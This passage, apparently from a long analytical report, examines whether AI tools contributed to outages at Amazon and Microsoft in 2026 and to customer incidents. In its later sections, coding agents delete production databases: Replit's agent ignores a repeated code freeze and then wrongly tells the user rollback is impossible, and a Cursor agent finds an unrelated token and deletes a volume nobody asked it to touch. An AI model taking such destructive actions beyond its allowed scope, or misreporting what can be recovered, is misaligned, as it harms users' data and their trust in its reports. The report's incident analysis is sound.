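This part of the statement is much harder to defend. By Amazon's own account, the AI tool gave wrong advice and the engineer followed it. In Quinn's summary of the company's position, an AI tool read stale documents and gave bad advice, which then broke production because safeguards were lacking. He adds that this "is… not the defense Amazon thinks it is".

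As with Kiro, the tool's part depends on what the engineer would have done without it. Amazon said Q "inferred" its advice, which suggests that the wiki page did not state it outright and that an engineer reading the page might never have reached the same conclusion. If the page did state the wrong instruction plainly, an engineer who searched the wiki by hand might have followed it too, and Q did little more than fetch the page.

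An AI tool's answer can also sound confident while omitting signs that its source is outdated. Someone who opens a wiki page may see that nobody has edited it for two years, or that a colleague has commented that it no longer applies. The engineer was more likely to see any such signs if Q linked to the page and the engineer opened the link, but Amazon has not said whether either happened.

In Amazon's favour, people also pass on outdated advice. A colleague might have recommended the old procedure just as confidently, and few people would then have blamed the outage on asking colleagues for advice. Engineers who change an important system are expected to check the advice they get, whoever gave it. Out-of-date documentation is also an old problem, and Amazon would have to fix it even if it stopped using AI.

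These points reduce Q's share of the responsibility but do not remove it. The outage required an outdated page, Q's wrong inference from it, an engineer who did not catch the mistake, and systems that let it spread. On the evidence available, Q's inference was a contributing factor. The internal review apparently went further and called Q a primary contributor. Amazon's reviewers had the records, so their description probably deserves more weight than the public statement, although outsiders have only a phrase from the review, not its reasoning.

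#### How this differs from the Kiro case

A role without permission to delete would have stopped Kiro's command in December, but restricting Q's access would not have prevented the March outage, because the engineer made the change with their own permissions. The useful safeguards in that case are current documentation, tests for absurd delivery times, and staged releases. Amazon said that it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but gave no details.

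Bad advice is also harder to trace than a bad command. When an agent deletes an environment, the activity log records the deletion and the role that carried it out, but when a person acts on an AI tool's answer, the log records only an ordinary change by that person. Investigators learn of the tool only if the engineer mentions it or they look through the chat history. Companies may therefore undercount outages caused by bad AI advice. They could also overcount them, since an engineer whose change has just lost the company 120,000 orders has some reason to emphasise that the advice came from an AI tool.

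### What the Financial Times corrected, and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon said that the Financial Times had corrected "some of its initial assertions" but did not list them. Neither Roytburg nor Rogelberg mentions a correction by the newspaper. Readers could easily mistake Amazon's rebuttal for a retraction by the newspaper, because the title of Amazon's post begins "Correcting the Financial Times report" and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* calls the post a "public correction" of the newspaper's story.

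The claims that Amazon specifically rejected are best treated as disputed: that AI-written code caused several outages, that AWS was involved, and that the company had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Amazon's statement does not address the deleted line in the briefing note, and Roytburg was still reporting the deletion on 12 March, a day after the statement appeared. Amazon's silence is weak evidence that the report was right, but the company had a good opportunity to object while it was publicly correcting a newspaper.

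Accounts conflict most over the approval rule. According to the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Other outlets disagree about the newspaper's source. PC Gamer attributes the rule to the briefing note, while Rogelberg attributes it to an email from Treadwell. Tom's Hardware reported a broader rule, that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes before deployment, without limiting it to changes by junior staff.

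Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement existed. Canadian Occupational Safety reports a narrower denial, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on "every" AI-assisted change. Read literally, that could mean some changes do need it. But "every" may be the journalist's paraphrase, and it does not appear in Amazon's published denial.

The newspaper may have misread the document, or Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted. The other documents best fit a third explanation, that Amazon tightened approval for every change to its most important systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. In that case, an engineer who used Q to alter the checkout would need more approvals than before, but Amazon could truthfully deny that it had introduced a rule specifically for engineers who use AI tools.

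A rule covering only AI-assisted changes would also have been hard to enforce. The change on 2 March would probably have looked to a reviewer like an ordinary edit by a person, so the rule would have applied only if the engineer had volunteered that the idea came from Q. Engineers who expect disclosure to cause a delay have a reason not to mention it. A rule based on which system is being changed does not depend on engineers disclosing their use of AI.

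### The 90-day reset

The stricter rules were part of what Amazon called a 90-day "code safety reset". It applied to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, such as those for ordering and payment, whose failure can directly affect shoppers. Treadwell wrote that the temporary measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store.

Before changing one of these systems, an engineer had to have two other people review the work, and had to document the change and get it approved in an internal tool. An automated system also checked the change against the company's central reliability rules. The Indian Express reported that Amazon had meanwhile told the owners of the 335 systems, along with their directors and vice-presidents, to audit how their organisations changed code in production.

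Requiring engineers to use the approval tool directly addresses the 5 March outage, provided they cannot bypass it. It is less clear that the requirement would have helped on 2 March. A second and third reader would have helped if one of them had known that the wiki was out of date, but they might equally have checked the same page and found that the change matched it.

For the longer term, Treadwell promised both "deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same change, such as a block on any release that would reach all customers at once. An agentic safeguard uses an AI agent to examine the change, and can look for problems that no rule covers. But its results may vary between runs, and if it draws on the same documents as the tool that advised the engineer, it may be misled in the same way and approve the mistake.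 A fixed limit on how far a change could spread would have worked on 2 March no matter how badly anyone had misread the wiki.

If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended around 8 June 2026. There appears to be no public account of whether Amazon then made the rules permanent, relaxed them or replaced them with the promised safeguards, or of whether serious outages became rarer.

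Even a published fall in outages would be hard to interpret. Amazon introduced the reset after an exceptionally bad week, and the weeks after such a week are usually better whatever the company does. Extra reviews also slow engineers down, so they make fewer changes. Suppose the 335 systems normally received 10,000 changes a week and one change in 5,000 caused a serious outage, for a total of two a week. If the new rules halved the number of changes, Amazon would have one serious outage a week, even if the reviewers caught no mistakes.

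The number of serious outages per thousand changes would be a more informative measure, if it were calculated separately for AI-assisted changes and compared with the rate over several months before March. Amazon would need to count changes based on AI advice as AI-assisted, or the outage of 2 March would be grouped with those that didn't involve AI.

Amazon still encouraged its engineers to use AI after the outages. In October 2026, Terkowitz, a vice-president and engineer in the division that runs the store, published a memo to Amazon's software engineers titled *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Terkowitz (2026) urges engineers who have not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so "as soon as possible".

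The memo is more critical of how Amazon measures that work. Parts of the company had tracked how much text engineers sent through AI models, how many engineers had adopted the tools, and how many code changes and reviews they completed. The memo calls these measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that treating them as targets could make systems more complex and more expensive. It still defends them as useful for now, saying they correlate well with results. Long-term outcomes would be a better measure, but the memo acknowledges that they can arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. The same problems make it hard to tell whether AI has made Amazon's store less reliable.

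## Providers' own outage reports, and the failures of November 2026

Amazon's documents about its store leaked, but cloud providers also publish post-incident reports on their largest outages. The engineers who write these reports have access to the logs, so the reports seem the obvious place to check whether AI tools contributed to an outage. The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 is a good test case. Microsoft denied within a day that AI was involved, and later traced the failure to code it had installed in July.

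### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November

Microsoft 365 is a subscription package that includes Outlook email, Teams meetings and the Office apps. Businesses and other organisations held more than 450 million paid subscriptions in January 2026, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. On 12 November most users lost access to their mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and that British hospitals cancelled some operations. A Microsoft executive told staff that no incident in the history of Exchange Online had affected customers more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*.

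The fault was in a networking gateway, a large group of servers that receive users' connections and pass them to the right service. Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's executive vice-president for Copilot, Agents and Platform, published a summary of the causes on 16 November. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) confirms that Microsoft then filed a full report, numbered MO1550821, on the website that its customers' administrators use. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, the full report lists four contributing factors: a software defect, missing gateway capacity, extra traffic from Teams, and peak demand in North America.

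The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had written for the gateway servers. Under some conditions it caused "lock contention". A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared item, such as a list of open connections, and contention occurs when other tasks have to wait for it. The defect was worse on newer machines because they had more processor cores, so more tasks could be waiting for the same lock at once.

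Lamanna wrote in the post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores. A staged release did not reveal the defect either. The fix rolled out worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without visible harm.

At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States caused connections to Teams to time out. Teams automatically moved its traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online was using. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. Lamanna attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the full report described it as part of the routine installation of a new version. The gateway showed no obvious problems for 15 hours, then began to fail when North American demand reached its daily peak.

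#### The cascade in small numbers

Suppose a gateway has seven identical servers, so losing one removes about 14 per cent of its capacity. The engineers believe, from tests on old machines, that each server can handle 100 requests a second, but because of the defect, a server freezes when it receives more than 75.

| Situation | Requests per second | Working servers | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
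| Ordinary peak | 420 | 7 | 60 |
| Peak, one server missing | 420 | 6 | 70 |
| Peak, with Teams traffic | 490 | 7 | 70 |
| Quiet hours, one server missing, with Teams traffic | 360 | 6 | 60 |
| Peak, one server missing, with Teams traffic | 490 | 6 | 82 |
| After one server freezes | 490 | 5 | 98 |
| After two servers freeze | 490 | 4 | 123 |

The gateway can handle either the loss of a server or the Teams traffic, and during quiet hours it can handle both. At the peak, the two together push each server to 82 requests, which looks safe to engineers who believe the limit is 100. The server with slightly more traffic than the others freezes first. The traffic system detects that it has stopped responding and sends its traffic to the other five, which makes them more likely to freeze too.

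Redirecting traffic normally keeps a service running when a server breaks, as long as the remaining servers have spare capacity and the fault affects only one machine. On 12 November every server had the same defect, and each redirection brought the servers still running closer to triggering it.

Microsoft had planned for a failure of this kind. NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July* describes thousands of "capacity units", grouped by region so that a failure in one group would not reach the next. In our example, a second group of seven servers in Europe might be handling 300 requests a second. If the barrier between the groups holds, only Americans lose their email. If it fails, the 490 American requests join the 300 European ones, each European server receives about 113 a second, and that group freezes too. Microsoft said a separate issue had stopped its barriers from working,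 but the published summaries do not identify it.

The defect spread through the gateway in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive. Lamanna's summary gives that figure for the whole gateway, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which describes the full report, gives it only for servers in North America.

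The example also shows why recovery took so long. If an engineer restarts one frozen server, it receives all 490 requests plus the backlog and freezes again at once. With the defect in place, even seven healthy servers could handle only 525 requests a second, which leaves almost no room to clear a backlog. Microsoft's engineers had the same problem, and outside mail servers made it worse by repeatedly resending undelivered messages. The engineers' usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change from months earlier, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, so they had to write an update that restored the older code. Then they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. Teams and several other services could move to a different gateway, but Exchange Online could not.

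Most of the reported remedies address these weaknesses. ITHome's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026) lists plans to keep redirected Teams traffic within the affected region by the end of 2026, to divide the gateway's capacity between services by early 2027, and to include the newest servers in load tests. These changes would help whether a person or an AI tool wrote the July fix.

### What Microsoft denied, and when

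On 13 November, while many customers were still without email, Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. In *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*, Nickelsburg read this as an attempt to quiet online rumours that staff cuts and a growing reliance on AI had caused the outage.

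Microsoft issued the denial early in the investigation, while its explanation of the failure was still changing, so it was not in a strong position to rule out AI as a contributor. It had first blamed "elevated load", then said that traffic had not risen and that servers had dropped out after failing health checks. In the statement that mentioned AI, it blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity and a recent network change. Three days later, Lamanna traced the failure to the July fix.

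But Microsoft's engineers probably knew more than its press office. They had begun to reverse the July change on some servers by 7:20 UTC on 13 November, so they knew which code to examine and could have looked up where it came from. Microsoft also repeated the denial after finishing its review, which makes the denial considerably more credible than it was on the first day.

It is less clear what the company was denying. Its denial about "AI / agents" could mean that no agent had changed the live gateway, the way Kiro changed Cost Explorer, or that no AI tool had helped to write, test or review the July fix. Accounts of the later denial differ on this point. International Business Times UK reports Microsoft as saying that "AI tooling" did not cause the incident, while El Cronista reports that the company ruled out the use of AI tools. Only the second wording, read literally, would cover an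 engineer who had asked an assistant for a few lines of code. The difference deserves attention because "no AI-written code", in Amazon's statements about its store, turned out to be compatible with bad advice from an AI tool.

The press accounts of MO1550821 do not identify who or what wrote the July fix. Some of Microsoft's engineers were using agents at the time. In August, ARY News' *Microsoft Copilot executive reveals how AI is changing software engineering* (2026) described a post in which Lamanna wrote that engineers in his organisation now directed agents to do programming tasks, and that he wanted the engineers to spend the time they saved on reliability, performance and security. An AI tool could therefore have had a part in the fix, but Lamanna was describing a general way of working, and the same could be said of almost any recent code at a large software company.

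The outage belongs with those where AI is only suspected. Even if somebody showed that an AI tool wrote the fix, we would still need to ask whether an engineer would have avoided the mistake. Lock contention is an old problem in software, and a person working with the same test machines might easily have missed it.

### The argument over a bad week

Several other failures followed within days. On 13 November a router problem at a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) site in Arkansas disrupted radar data and aircraft communications and led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts on 16 November, and United Airlines pilots lost several applications for half an hour. The next day the National Security Agency's internal network for classified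 information failed.

That Monday, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing to the outages. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) asked several experts about the idea and also reported the organisations' own explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment, and United cited an unspecified technology problem. None of these explanations mentions an AI tool, but only Microsoft's is detailed enough for an outsider to follow what went wrong.

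Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. She called them cascading failures, a type of failure that is decades old, and said they had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". She compared them to a broken traffic light that sends drivers into the surrounding streets until the whole area is jammed.

Her comparison fits the Microsoft outage and shows that a huge outage can have an ordinary cause. But Mullin's suggestion was about where faults come from, and a cascade only explains how they spread. A defect in newly written code was one of the conditions for Microsoft's cascade. Fong-Jones is right that such defects long predate AI coding agents, but that does not establish who wrote the one in the gateway.

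The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to the search for a pattern. He told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they exist, and tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. Simple arithmetic supports him. If three outages fall at random within 30 days, all three will fall within seven days of one another about one time in seven, so a cluster unusual enough to make headlines doesn't need a shared cause.

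David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, was more worried. He argued that organisations were removing cross-checks, tests and safeguards to make complex systems faster and cheaper. This could link outages that share no bug or supplier. It only partly fits Microsoft's case, because the company tested the July fix and released it in stages. The tests used the wrong machines, but nobody has shown that speed or cost was the reason.

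#### Counting outages

Downdetector's figures support both the view that November was exceptional and the view that it was not. The site received nearly 6 million problem reports in the United States in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year, but it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five.

The first figure mostly measures how many people noticed. An Outlook failure on a working day can produce more complaints than a dozen failures of less popular services. The 6 million are user reports, and thousands of them may concern the same event, although Walker's article at one point calls the record week the highest for "outages".

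The number of major outages is a better measure for judging Mullin's suggestion, since faulty AI-assisted changes should produce more failures, including in services that few people use. A count of three doesn't suggest an increase, but it is only weak evidence against one. If major outages occur at random, averaging five every 30 days, about a quarter of 30-day periods will have three or fewer. AI tools could have raised that average from five to six without anyone being able to detect it from one month's figures.

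### Did AI-discovered flaws force hurried patching?

AI may have contributed to the outages even if people wrote all the code, because AI models now find security flaws much faster than before. Software companies have to repair these flaws before attackers use them, and every repair may break something. US Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said on 17 November that officials had looked closely at the recent outages and ruled out cyberattacks. Deutscher reported Clayton as saying that the authorities believed the disruptions had occurred because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale".

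There is good evidence that patching has increased. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed at least 570 flaws in its July 2026 update, almost three times the record it had set in June, and credited AI with finding more of them. By October the monthly figure was about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*.

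Engineers have also been under pressure. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting in which a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to fix the bugs that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was finding. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents.

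An eightfold rise in repairs does not necessarily mean an eightfold rise in outages. Microsoft's customers still install one bundle a month, although each bundle now contains more changes that could interact badly. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often a repair causes a serious failure. At an invented rate of one in 10,000, 170 repairs a month would cause a serious failure about every five years, and 1,400 a month would cause one about every seven months. Haste could also raise the rate, because engineers would have less time to test each repair.

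The explanation holds for a particular outage only if the failed change was a security repair, AI had found the flaw, and the company had rushed the repair. The public evidence does not establish all three for any of the November failures. Clayton may have seen records that outsiders have not, but he was speaking about a group of outages with several different stated causes. According to Entrepreneur, most of them followed a system upgrade that went wrong, and an upgrade may have nothing to do with security.

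The July gateway fix was probably not among the record batch of repairs that Microsoft released that month for Windows users, because Lamanna said that it applied only to the Microsoft 365 gateways and not to Windows more broadly. It could still have been a security repair to Microsoft's own servers, but the pace of its release suggests otherwise. Microsoft took several weeks to install it worldwide, whereas one of the company's executives complained in a November memo that an urgent repair in another incident had taken five or six days. Engineers may have written the fix in a hurry and released it slowly, but there is no evidence that they did.

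The argument about patching may matter more for future outages than for those of November. In the same memo, the executive wrote that Microsoft should be able to repair its most urgent security problems safely worldwide within an hour of detecting them. That would give attackers less time, but it would also leave little time for a staged release to expose a bad repair. The July defect would have gone unnoticed at either speed, because it appeared only when several conditions coincided. A more ordinary mistake, however, might show up after a day on a few servers but not after ten minutes.

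Reuters reported that Microsoft also plans to have AI agents help its engineers interpret system health data during outages. That help would be useful, because during the November failure its engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and struggled to keep track of one another's theories. If agents do this work, future outage reports will have to cover their part in the repair as well as any part in the original fault.

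### Large outages from ordinary automation

Earlier outages provide a baseline for judging these suspicions. Providers have long used conventional programs to configure their systems, which can cause enormous failures even when no language model is involved.

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database service that relies on automatic programs to update the records that tell other computers where to find it. By AWS's account, one copy of such a program ran late and applied an old set of records. Another copy, which was clearing away old records, then deleted that set. This left DynamoDB's entry for northern Virginia empty, so other computers could not find the database, and AWS services that depended on it failed too. Each program followed its instructions, but the order in which they happened to act caused the failure.

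Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs visitors to websites and apps, failed twice in October 2025. On 9 October, Microsoft was cleaning up faulty customer settings created by an unknown bug. The clean-up bypassed a protection system, and the settings crashed servers in Europe and Africa. Microsoft said the failure interrupted 26 per cent of the service's capacity there, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Microsoft attributed the second failure, on 29 October, to an "inadvertent configuration change", according to Boston University's notice *Microsoft 365 (Azure) Service Degraded* (2025). That phrase could describe a change made by a person, a script or an agent.

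Another Azure outage, on 23 July 2026, disconnected much of Microsoft's West US region for almost five hours. flyingpenguin's *Bad Brains*, a scathing blog post about the company, summarizes Microsoft's preliminary review. An engineer had asked to isolate a few network paths for maintenance. A bug in the program that translated such requests into instructions for individual devices caused it to include many more devices than the request named. Automatic safety checks approved the work as harmless, and customers were affected in the same minute the work began. Engineers took about three hours to trace the outage to their own maintenance.

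The safety checks were supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would stay healthy. The blog post suggests two ways they could have failed. They may have examined the original request, which was safe, rather than the instructions the program produced from it. Or they may have examined the faulty instructions and wrongly approved them. In the railway's case, a manager might ask to close platforms 3 and 4, and a program might turn this into an order to close platforms 3 to 14. A check on the manager's request would find nothing wrong. The check has to compare the order sent to the signals with what the manager wanted.

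Messageware (2026), a software vendor, sees the same pattern in a February 2026 incident at Cloudflare and a May 2026 outage of Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. It says that in each case a bug elsewhere in the automation defeated a well-designed safety check. The Cloudflare incident involved the system that networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The Azure OpenAI outage affected an AI service, but that does not mean AI caused it.

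*Bad Brains* emphasises that Microsoft had been advertising an AI system called Brain, which the company credited with helping to make changes to Azure safe. The post's headline calls the July outage a "Microsoft AI demonstration". Yet the review it summarises attributes the outage to a bug in the translation program and names no AI tool as a factor. The post's better point is that Brain is also missing from the account of how engineers found the fault. This may be a fair criticism of Microsoft's marketing, but it is not evidence that AI caused the outage.

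These cases show that a sudden, widespread failure after an automated change is not a sign of AI. They are less useful as a baseline for judging whether AI has made such failures more common. The programs that malfunctioned were ordinary automation, but the engineers who wrote them may have used AI assistants, as many engineers already did by October 2025. Outages from that month therefore can't be treated as pre-AI when comparing them with later ones.

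### How much silence proves

Post-incident reports rarely identify the author of faulty code. The University of Pennsylvania's *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2026), a running copy of Microsoft's notices to the university, contains typical examples. In the autumn of 2026, some people on emergency calls in Teams could not mute themselves, and Microsoft gave the root cause as "a code mismatch" between components. The notice covers who was affected, when the problem began and when it ended, which is enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the calls work again.

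Providers also have a legitimate reason to leave authors out of outage reports, since engineers are more candid about mistakes when a report does not single anyone out. If an AI tool was partly the author, this custom also hides the tool's involvement.

How much we can infer from a report that doesn't mention AI depends on how often providers disclose its role. Suppose that before reading a report, we think it equally likely that an AI tool did or did not contribute to an outage. If providers mention the tool in only one of every 20 cases where it contributed, a report with no mention of AI should lower our estimate from 50 per cent to about 49. If they mention it in 19 of 20 such cases, the same omission should lower our estimate to about 5 per cent. The actual disclosure rate is unknown, but notices like those in the Pennsylvania collection suggest that it is closer to the first figure.

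An explicit denial deserves more weight than silence, because a company that denies a role for AI risks embarrassment if an employee later leaks a record that contradicts it. Microsoft's denial is therefore better evidence than its July review, which didn't say whether AI was involved. How much better depends on whether Microsoft checked where the gateway fix came from, which the company could clarify in one sentence.

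Even a provider that wanted to record whether a person or an AI wrote its code would find it difficult. In mid-2026 the security company Wiz found a flaw in code published by Snowflake, a data company, and mistakenly announced that GitHub's AI assistant Copilot had written it. The change listed Copilot as a co-author, but a Snowflake engineer had written the faulty lines, according to ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, and Wiz corrected its post. An automated AI scan had examined those lines but did not flag the flaw. Wiz's chief technology officer said it was becoming harder to tell whether people or AI had done the work, and that a list of co-authors was not enough.

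Such lists can miss an AI tool's involvement or record involvement that didn't happen. They leave out a tool that only gave advice, as at Amazon on 2 March. Maruccia reports in *Microsoft made Copilot a co-author on every VS Code project* that Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular program for writing software, for a time named Copilot as co-author of every change. The label appeared even on work by developers who had switched the AI features off. Microsoft called the labelling a bug and withdrew it after complaints.

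## Customers' accounts of agents that deleted live systems

Customers are sometimes more open than cloud providers about a failure, especially just after losing a database. Several have published the commands that an AI coding agent ran and the instructions they had given it. These failures were far smaller than the outages at Amazon and Microsoft, but they are easier to follow. In the clearest case, the customer and the hosting company both published the same command.

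### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit hosts apps and sells an AI agent that builds them from a customer's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was developing a product with the agent in a 12-day experiment. He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, and repeated the instruction 11 times, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*. During the freeze the agent deleted his production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. It had described recreating the tables as the cleanest fix.

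Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working "in development" had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work". Press accounts conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, while California Insider reported in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* that he had no way to reverse the changes. His own post is the better source. It has the same date as his announcement of the deletion, so the recovery probably took a day or less.

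Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit also began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### A cleanup with the wrong list

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning to work with data. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. He describes what followed in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

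Grigorev managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that builds cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a list, called the state file, of everything it has built. Its "apply" command creates whatever is missing from the list, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on it. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the DataTalks.Club course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

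Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole system as missing and began to build a second copy. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Without his noticing, Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed "destroy" as a cleaner way to finish the job. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not stop it.

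The mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune called the root cause, explains only the duplicates. The cleanup led to an outage because the two lists had been swapped. If the old list had stayed on the old computer, "destroy" could not have deleted the course platform.

The command removed the database, the network, the servers and every backup that Grigorev could see. AWS's support staff confirmed that the request was to delete everything, then found one more backup on their side. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, recovering more than 1.9 million rows of students' answers. Grigorev reports no change to AWS's products. Afterwards, he switched on the deletion protection that AWS already offered and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

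### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments and to track vehicles. PocketOS kept its data on Railway, a cloud platform much smaller than AWS. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system.

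In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how the agent deleted the production database. The agent found that two sets of login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, a long password that lets a program give commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were stored in the same volume as the database.

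The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest backup PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Railway told Crane it had recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware.

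Railway confirmed most of this. In the company's published reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab quotes the same command and agrees that it took effect immediately. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the instruction directly had no such window. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

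Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers could not restrict one to a single environment. Abdelwahab replied that they could restrict tokens, but that Railway had not made the choice obvious and PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind. Railway's account of this is more specific and probably right. But the narrower tokens it describes limit which projects a program can reach, not which actions it can take there. If PocketOS needed to manage web addresses in production, a narrower token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

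They also differ on backups. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, whether or not the customer sets up backups. Crane could not see these copies, so they were little help to a rental desk on Saturday morning, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too broad. The new delay covers deletion of a whole volume, but an agent with the database's password could still empty the tables inside it.

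### Three recurring conditions

In July 2026, an agent emptied the tables of a live database hosted on Supabase, a database hosting service. A developer posting on Reddit as Alone_Ad_3375 had let Claude Opus 5 run commands on the database, which belonged to a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, explains that the agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma makes the comparison in a scratch database, which it wipes first, and the agent had given it the address of the live one.

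All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared altogether because Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the site had almost no users, and the developer recovered 96 pages and regenerated 21 that had no backup. The case rests on one anonymous post, but the mechanism is plausible. The agent's command was nominally a comparison, so a filter that looked for words such as "delete" would not have blocked it.

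The table compares all four cases by three conditions that made the deletions possible or harder to reverse.

| Case | Credential wider than the task | Destructive command with no separate confirmation | Backups reachable by the same credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes: development work, access to production | Yes: the freeze was only an instruction | No: the rollback worked |
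| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Yes: one setup covered both websites | Partly: Grigorev saw the plan and let it run | Mostly: AWS held one hidden copy |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes: a token for web addresses could delete volumes | Yes | Mostly: Railway held copies elsewhere |
| Supabase website, July 2026 | Yes: direct access to the live database | Yes | Unclear: some backups survived |

All four agents had more access than their tasks needed. The third condition best explains the recovery times. Lemkin could use an ordinary rollback, while Grigorev and Crane had to wait for a hosting company to retrieve a copy they had not known about.

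The table oversimplifies the role of confirmation. Grigorev read the proposal to run "destroy" and accepted it, so another prompt with the same words would probably not have stopped him, though one that named the course database might have.

We know about these cases only because somebody chose to write about them. Many other projects probably meet all three conditions and have never lost anything. Nobody publishes the number of tasks that went well, so we cannot tell from these cases, or from the December outage at AWS, how often agents make such mistakes. Three cases with Claude also do not show that it is more dangerous than other models, since it may be more popular with people who post about their mistakes.

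Public complaints also vary greatly in quality. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on the public issue tracker for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the user lasertiger claims that the damage cost more than $10,000. A complaint like this is a reason to check the logs, but it doesn't confirm an outage. Other accounts disappear before anyone can check them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 Reddit post, gone within days, about an agent that deleted some 48,000 working files from a developer's computer.

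The PocketOS account is stronger because Railway accepted the main facts, though it had good reason to dispute them. But Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post, and Railway was defending a product it wanted people to connect to AI agents. Their agreement about the command is therefore more credible than either side's view of who was to blame.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

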